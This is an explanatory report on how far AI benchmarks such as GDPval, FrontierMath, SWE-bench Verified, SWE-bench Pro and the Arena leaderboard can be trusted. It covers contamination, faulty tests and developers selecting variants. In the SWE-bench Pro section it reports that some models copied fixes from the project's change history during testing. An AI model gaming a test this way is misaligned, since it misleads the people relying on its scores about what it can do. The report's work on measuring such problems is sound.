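OpenAI commissioned GDPval's tasks, holds the unpublished ones, ran the comparisons and chose to publish the results. There is little sign that it used this control to favour its own models, since its first results ranked a competitor's model first. It has more influence through how it defines valuable work. Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with two other tests with similar aims. The Remote Labor Index, by CAIS and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had completed for clients, and APEX-Agents, by Mercor, uses tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law.

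| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average time for a human | How it judges success | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts prefer the model's work or call it a tie | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI model checks the work against a list of facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio and other multimedia projects | 29 hours | Experts find the model's work at least as good | 4% |

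A single test can't show how close AI is to replacing most office workers. The first row alone could suggest that this might happen soon, and the last that it is nowhere near. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and needs software for images and 3D models, which the test's harnesses supported poorly. Brand and Burnham expect AI to be more useful as scores on all three tests rise, but they think even very high scores wouldn't show that it can do a whole job.

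In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a benchmark that rejects GDPval's way of choosing tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a test of frontier models shouldn't select sectors by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. They chose eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and excluded government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%.

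OpenAI still treats GDPval as a measure of economic value. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, December 2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval go along with faster growth in business use of OpenAI's frontier models. This is some evidence that the benchmark measures something customers want, but a better model tends to improve on many tests at once, so another benchmark might have predicted the growth equally well. OpenAI has also released a test of everyday tasks, such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork, described in *LifeVal*.

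### A statistical test for gaming

If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they report scores on, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests this in an appendix. Three of the paper's five writers work at Epoch AI. The other two work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research and is one of the developers in the test.

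The main part of the paper places models and benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α_b · (*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C*_m is the model's ability and *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By their estimate, the ability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year.

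The test for gaming has five steps:

1. The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it at least once.
2. They dropped all benchmarks from before 2024, because those that developers ignore tend to be newer and harder. This left nine optimised benchmarks. They compared these with the ten other benchmarks that had results for the most models.
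3. They estimated each model's ability twice, once from each group. Two separate estimates have no common scale, so they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor.
4. They repeated this with different anchors and averaged the differences between the two estimates.
5. To see what chance alone would produce, they divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and measured the differences again.

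On average, models seemed 0.12 units more able on the optimised benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, this is about two and a half months of progress, although Ho and colleagues put it at a sixth of a year. An average of 22% of random divisions produced a gap that large, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on the anchor. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically.

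With only 19 benchmarks, however, the test could miss a lot of gaming. Its own figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If the random gaps are normally distributed around zero, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the researchers counted gaps in both directions. The observed gap would then have had to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant at the 5% level. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting gaming, the true effect would have had to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten best models in the data were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so the test could easily have missed inflation as large as the difference between first and tenth place.

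Another problem, which more benchmarks would not solve, is that the method can only find gaming that helps some models more than others. Suppose developers tune for a benchmark so that every model performs on it as if it were half a unit more able. In the equation, its scores become σ(α_b · (*C*_m + 0.5 − *D*_b)), which equals σ(α_b · (*C*_m − (*D*_b − 0.5))). The fit can match these scores perfectly by making the benchmark half a unit easier and leaving the models' abilities unchanged. If the anchor itself is inflated in this way, both estimates rise equally, so the gap between them is still zero. Recht and colleagues faced the same limitation in their ImageNet study.

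The labels are also rough, because a developer may report a benchmark once without ever having trained for it, or practise tasks very similar to those in a benchmark it never reports. Such errors make the two groups more alike and so shrink the gap. But developers may also report the tests on which their models happen to do well, which would widen the gap without any tuning. An average over nine benchmarks can also hide serious gaming of one. The leaderboard Arena, where private testing inflated some developers' scores, was not among the 19.

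The result does count against the strong claim that some developers' models gained many months of apparent progress from tuning for published tests, while their competitors did no such tuning. It also agrees with the experiment on new school mathematics problems, in which the frontier models of the time showed almost no drop in scores. Epoch AI itself ran the tests for three of the benchmarks from 2024 or later, including SWE-bench Verified, so those scores would not include any advantage that developers get from their own harnesses.

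Claude models did better than the same equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for programming and Google DeepMind more for images. But these results can't show whether Claude models are better at programming in general or only at SWE-bench Verified.

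### Which benchmarks keep separating the best models

Benchmarks can also become uninformative when the best models score close to the maximum. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very difficult mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (abstract reasoning) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). The next model can hardly improve on these scores.

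Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how often benchmarks saturate and whether their design can delay it. They call a benchmark saturated if its best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are bunched together at a low level, they call it stagnation, because a better kind of model may separate them again.

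To measure saturation, they take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ and divide the difference by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*),

where *n* is the number of items. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²). It is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The researchers count a benchmark as highly saturated from 0.7 upwards.

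The usual formula for the standard error divides by *n*, not √*n*. The researchers chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. This choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 92% on the 200-item ferry test and the fifth-best scores 88%. The square root treats the test as if it had only 14 items and gives an index of 0.88, which is high saturation. Using all 200 items gives an index of 0.17, which is low.

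The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum. Five models that all scored about 40% would get a high value, although the researchers define that as stagnation. The index is therefore better for judging whether a benchmark still separates the leading models than whether they have mastered it.

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and recent results, then added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. The final sample has 60 benchmarks, all text-only. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, languages, answer format and other features.

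Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or more. The exact count is not very reliable, because only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories when the researchers used the full number of items in the formula. The benchmarks' order was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so comparisons between designs are more reliable than the count.

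| Feature | What the comparison found | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated among benchmarks up to two years old, 54.5% among those over five years old | The trend is not statistically significant by itself |
| More items | Less saturation | The number of items is part of the index |
| Items by experts | Less saturation than other benchmarks of similar age | The types of benchmark differ in age |
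| Several languages | Less saturation | These benchmarks are 16 months younger on average |
| Open-ended answers | No meaningful difference from multiple choice and similar formats | Only about 30 benchmarks in each group |
| Items built from templates | No significant difference | Only 14 benchmarks use templates |
| Hidden items | No significant difference | Only 4 benchmarks hide them |

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed the features together, age and size had the most consistent effects. Part of the effect of size is automatic, because the formula gives a larger test a lower index even if the scores are the same. But a test with more items can also detect smaller differences between models, which is a real benefit.

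A test's age could matter because developers have had longer to optimise for older tests, or because models have improved since the makers of those tests set their difficulty. The study can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that being well known does a test little harm, since how often a test was cited or appeared in developers' reports had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for age.

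Benchmarks designed by experts look more promising, since ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard were still unsaturated after years of use. But such findings go out of date quickly. For example, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on a later test in the ARC-AGI series.

The finding on hidden items has attracted attention because many people see secrecy as the obvious protection. In slides for a talk on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) put private test sets first in a list headed "Myth Busting". Four benchmarks are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, four chosen at random from the 60 would have matched that result about 6% of the time. A count of saturated benchmarks therefore could not have shown a significant benefit at the usual 5% level, however well secrecy worked. The researchers compared the index itself, which contains more information than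 a count, but the sample is still very small.

A benchmark can saturate without its scores being inflated. Hidden items can prevent the inflation that comes from training on leaked answers, but if every leading developer's models really get better at a task, their scores will approach the maximum whether or not the items are secret. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can reflect real mastery.

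## FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, two benchmarks shaped by OpenAI

Keeping a benchmark's problems secret protects it only against developers who cannot see them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was kept from the public, but OpenAI paid for the problems and could read most of the solutions. The programming test SWE-bench Verified is entirely public. OpenAI chose its 500 tasks in 2024 and in 2026 advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it.

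### The agreement behind FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. A program can check each answer, which is often a whole number. Earlier models solved no more than 2% of the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

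Many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI supported it. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding in January 2025. Its writer believed that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay private and that they expected only Epoch AI to run the test. Epoch AI had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

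Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. OpenAI's promise not to train on the material was only verbal.

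Epoch AI explained that a benchmark of this size was expensive and that it had approached several possible funders. Under its contract, it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly. It asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them, without naming the company. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness.

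Epoch AI's early statements about the holdout also conflicted. Fortune (2025) quotes Besiroglu as saying that a set unseen by OpenAI allowed independent checks. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the set was still in development. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

### What critics feared

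In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the planned 50 problems were not a real holdout, because if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, so could OpenAI. OpenAI's competitors couldn't see the questions. Glazer had said OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. Romer replied that a lie can be profitable if it lasts long enough for a company to win its market. He also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3. His argument about the holdout is sound, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had the problems solved.

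Others worried less about training than about OpenAI using its own copy to test experimental models as often as it liked. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule out such testing. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* contrasts it with a private test that Epoch AI would run only on new releases, which would give OpenAI much less guidance.

OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders cannot verify this. One contributor to the benchmark wrote that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it and developers often train on test data without noticing. Access to FrontierMath may have given OpenAI only a modest advantage, since it could also have written its own practice problems.

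### What independent runs showed

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, far below the 25% OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, OpenAI's research chief had said the model got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power to answer.

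The model had changed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks found the released o3 much weaker than the version it had tested in December.

The problems may also have differed. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. A score of 25.2% on that set would mean solving about 45 problems. If the larger set included all 45 and o3 solved none of the others, o3 would still score about 16%. The choice of problems could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

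The smaller o3-mini had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32% with Epoch AI's 11%. Such differences could come from OpenAI's harness and computing budget or from tuning on the problems, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

A better check is to compare an OpenAI model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. By early 2026, the private part of FrontierMath had 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 48 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all the problem statements and 237 of the solutions in Tiers 1–3, and 28 problems with their solutions in Tier 4. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 Tier 4 problems completely. The table combines results from that publication with those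 in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. These results make heavy memorisation of the Tier 4 solutions unlikely. But GPT-5.2 Pro scored 32 points higher on the withheld problems, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a benefit from having seen the others.

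In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the comparison could easily miss an inflation of 10 points. Testing competitors' models on the same two groups would help, because if they also scored 10 points higher on the problems OpenAI could see, the difference would probably be due to difficulty.

### Errors in the answers, and access today

Errors in FrontierMath's problems turned out to be a bigger issue than leaks. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, released in June, repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

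Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's special access therefore did not give it a lasting lead, though it may have helped o3 in 2024.

Keeping the problems secret probably delayed the discovery of these errors. Only Epoch AI, OpenAI and the people who worked on the problems could examine the full set, so other developers could not report errors in problems they had not seen. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

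In September 2026, Epoch AI released a test that avoids leaked solutions in another way. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematical questions that nobody had answered as of August. Each is a statement written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and models must prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. There were no answers to leak at release, but once someone publishes a proof, later models may learn it.

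### How SWE-bench works and how OpenAI cut it down

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real fixes to 12 open-source Python programs. Each item starts with an issue (a user's bug report or request for a change) that the maintainers later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue.

Two groups of tests then check the repair. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The second already passes and must still pass, to check that the repair has not broken anything else. The model sees neither group and gets credit only if every test passes.

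This makes scoring automatic, but the tests come from the original repair and may require details that are missing from the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a setting that the program ignored. To pass, a model had to produce a warning worded exactly as the maintainers had agreed in a later discussion that the model could not see.

OpenAI wanted to fix such faults because it used SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and a score that was too low could hide a risk. It worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 items. Three developers rated each item for vague instructions and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept only the most severe rating, so one reviewer who saw a serious fault was enough to exclude an item.

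The review removed 68.3% of the items. OpenAI then chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the difficult ones as it could. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible items. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the repairs in training, because the items came from public websites.

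### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI selected 138 items that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue did not ask for. For one of these items, the original repair had fixed three separate problems, but the model received a description of only one.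 The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited items. It amounts to about 82 items, or 16% of all 500 in the benchmark. The true total may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 items that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

By late 2026 the best score in Vals AI's table was 97.0%, although an honest model could score at most 83.6% if all 82 faulty items were impossible to solve. That ceiling would have left little room to measure progress beyond the earlier best score of 80.9%, though the test could still have compared weaker models. If the model that scored 97.0% attempted all 500 items, it failed only about 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of those items were solvable, or the model relied on prior knowledge or guesses about what the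 tests required.

OpenAI had already seen signs of such knowledge in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this setting was added to the program around that time.

### What the contamination probes found

OpenAI next tried to draw out what models had memorised. It gave GPT-5 the issue, the original fix and the tests for each item, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. After each turn, another model judged how much new information the answer contained. For answers with strong signs of memorisation, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts. OpenAI's researchers then manually reviewed the examples they published.

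All three models could recall details of at least some items:

- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title and produced the exact lines that the maintainers had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the lines that a repair had removed, including a comment, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only an item's identification number and gave details of the issue and the repair, including the line numbers.

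These examples vary in strength as evidence of contamination. The lines that Claude reproduced were in the old code, which a model can access during the test anyway. Having memorised them would help only if the model had also memorised that the repair was to delete them. Gemini's answer is harder to explain without exposure to the issue and its repair. A model can also learn a repair from later versions of the program without being trained on the benchmark itself. This still gives the model an unfair advantage, but does not necessarily mean that the developer deliberately trained it on the test.

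The probes show that contamination reached models from three developers, but OpenAI did not publish the share of items that each model could recall. It reported that models were more likely to solve items they had seen, but did not say by how much. The probes therefore cannot show which developer's score was most inflated, by how much, or how contamination affected the ranking.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's makers, rejects the general claim that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. Press (2026), which was not a direct reply to the audit, argues that models do not simply memorise the answers, because they score close to 0% on these benchmarks at first. This is a good argument against the idea that models memorise every repair on the web. It applies less to later models, which may have seen the same repairs many times in copies and discussions of the benchmark.

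### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. Of these tasks, 731 are public and 276 come from companies' private code. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says the public tasks use code whose licences may discourage developers from training on it. OpenAI probed models for contamination on SWE-bench Pro and found some, but it was much rarer than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

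OpenAI had checked the benchmark for leaks more thoroughly than for scoring errors. The day after the recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users should have been able to register without an email address, but every test supplied one. In another, the tests required the wrong result, so a correct repair would fail. A commenter who had checked the whole benchmark judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and said the benchmark's makers had not replied to a report.

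In eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Some of the rise probably came from better harnesses. Wombatech, a commercial comparison site, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness, while the best score in Scale AI's standard setup in June 2026 was 59.1%, by GPT-5.4.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, some time after mid-June 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents examined these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings classed 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, this time without naming a replacement. Scale AI does not appear to have answered the audit publicly.

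A model can still pass a task classed as broken. The top model scored 80.3% on 731 tasks, failing 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the researcher classed as broken, or at least 105 of those on the engineers' list. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

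The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied fixes from the project's change history during the test. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its programming index for this reason in mid-June. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue.

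### Leaked answers and bad scoring

Exposure to the answers can only raise a model's score, but scoring errors can lower it, when strict tests reject good repairs, or raise it, when lenient tests accept bad ones. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of the original programs reviewed repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. The finding is therefore better evidence of what a passing score means than of what the agents could achieve with feedback.

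The two faults also reinforce each other, because strict scoring can turn a small leak into a real advantage. If a test requires a function called "get_annotation", a model that remembers the original repair passes, while an equally capable model that has never seen it fails. A fairer test would accept both solutions, so remembering the repair would help less.

Contamination and unfair tests need different remedies, though. Writing new tasks keeps models from reusing memorised answers, but the new tests may be just as unfair. With better tests, a model can still pass by repeating a correct repair it has memorised. OpenAI's move to SWE-bench Pro reduced contamination but left the scoring problem largely in place. Similarly, Epoch AI's safeguards for FrontierMath concerned who could see the solutions, but many of the problems contained errors.

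### When the tested company is also the auditor

OpenAI did work that few outsiders could have done. It paid dozens of engineers, ran o3 64 times on each item and read its own models' reasoning, where it found a memorised detail, "edit_only". It also published evidence that its own models were contaminated and withdrew its advice within months. Without OpenAI's money, Epoch AI might not have been able to build FrontierMath at that size.

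But OpenAI also chose to audit only items that o3 often failed. It was therefore bound to find mostly tests that were too strict, and correcting these raises scores. Tests that were too lenient would mostly be among the items that o3 passed, which nobody reviewed. OpenAI need not have intended to favour itself, since failures are a natural place to look for faults. The later audit of SWE-bench Pro also covered lenient tests.

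Retiring a test can change which system leads a ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test in its index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the test retired. The evidence against the test was still good, and an outside firm and a LessWrong writer had criticised it earlier. They could do so because the tasks were public. Nobody outside the FrontierMath agreement could check that benchmark's problems in the same way.

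These two cases show that a developer can own a prominent benchmark without most of its contributors knowing, and that tasks can be unfair even after three engineers have reviewed each one. But two benchmarks from one company cannot show how common such arrangements are. They are also unusually well documented, because contributors complained about FrontierMath and OpenAI published its audits of SWE-bench Verified. Only OpenAI's training and testing records could settle whether FrontierMath influenced the development of o3.

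## Arena, a leaderboard whose customers include the companies it ranks

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified have fixed tasks, which models can memorise and a developer can own. On the leaderboard Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and vote on the answers, so it has no fixed tasks or answer key. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. It is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

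### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, such as one for a week of vegetarian dinner plans, and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle, and it discards the vote if an answer reveals which model wrote it.

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also rates players in sports and online games. It gives each model a score *R* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

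P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

If model A has a score of 1250 and model B has 1200, A should win about 57% of their battles. If the lead were 100 points, A should win about 64%. Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired, as long as they are connected through battles with other models.

With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points. Arena's ranking accounts for this uncertainty, so models with similar scores can share a rank.

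The votes measure what people prefer, which may differ from what is correct or useful. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, became suspicious of the leaderboard when a Gemini model led it by a wide margin but did worse when he used it himself. One person's experience is weak evidence, but a voter can easily prefer a fluent answer to a more accurate one. LMArena describes research that tries to separate the effects of tone and formatting from those of helpfulness.

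### Private tests and the best of many variants

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names. The most detailed study of this practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, led the study, and researchers at several universities took part. They became interested after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than competing closed models.

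The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles with the leaderboard's history from January 2024 to April 2025, which covers 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had removed private models from these records. To find them, the researchers collected another 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them.

The researchers identified 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta models appeared only on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. These counts rely on the models' answers about themselves, so some may be wrong. Meta was about to release Llama 4, so it was probably testing more models than usual.

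A developer with 27 candidates can release the one with the highest score. In the first version of the paper, a simulation that drew scores from a normal distribution around 1200 suggested that testing ten variants would raise the best score by about 100 points. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that this result depended entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the scores.

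The criticism is fair, since doubling the spread would double the gain. Singh and colleagues later simulated actual battles and got a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary in the revised paper still has the old figure.

Arena also objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. The two need separate estimates because choosing the highest-scoring variant misleads readers only to the extent that its score reflects luck rather than a better model. The table lists what each estimate measures.

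| Estimate | Variants | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation by Singh and colleagues | 10 | Gain of about 100 points | A spread of scores that the researchers chose |
| Their revised simulation | 20, differing | Gain of about 50 points | Luck and real differences |
| Their estimate for identical models | 50, identical | Gain of about 18 points | Luck |
| Arena's simulation | 50, identical | Gain of about 11 points | Luck |
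| Live test | 2, identical | 17 points apart | Luck |
| Live test | 2, differing | 38 points apart | Luck and possibly real differences |

The two estimates for identical models are fairly close. Singh and colleagues use an approximation that is somewhat too high for 50 variants, while the exact formula for the best of *N* gives about 14 points. A model with a 14-point lead wins about 52% of its battles, a difference that hardly matters to a user but can affect a ranking.

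For the live test, Cohere submitted two copies of its small model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. As LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out, their uncertainty ranges overlap, so a gap of this size is normal statistical noise. A developer that can publish only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

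Cohere also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap only slightly, so part of the gap may be a real difference in how much people liked the answers.

When variants differ in quality, the highest scorer tends to be a better model, as on a fixed test. In one of the paper's examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With that spread, luck accounts for only about 9% of the variance in their measured scores after 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat the whole gain as bias. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

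But a comparison can be unfair even when the scores are accurate. In another simulation, a developer with slightly weaker models tests several and publishes the best, while a developer with stronger models submits only one. The first developer can rank higher. The leaderboard ranks the two published models correctly but gives a misleading impression of which developer generally builds better ones.

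### Practising on Arena's conversations

Developers can also gain from the conversations that pass through Arena, even if they test only one variant. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to request data from Arena, which at the time of the study shared 20% of the conversations involving the developer's models.

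Developers also get more data when Arena shows their models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled. The highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Some daily samples had only about 100 battles, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

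To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same but took 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
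|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline 112% gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard. It comes from training on Arena data, not from choosing among variants. It does not imply a 112% higher Arena score, and Arena objects that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters.

The experiment is still relevant to the leaderboard because Arena's own team published ArenaHard, whose rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. A model that improves this much on ArenaHard would therefore probably do better on Arena too, though perhaps by less. The correlation is for models in general and may be weaker for those trained on this kind of prompt.

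Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena, because the MMLU scores did not rise. But a model can get better at answering everyday requests without getting better at MMLU's exam questions, so a test with conversations from another source would have been more informative.

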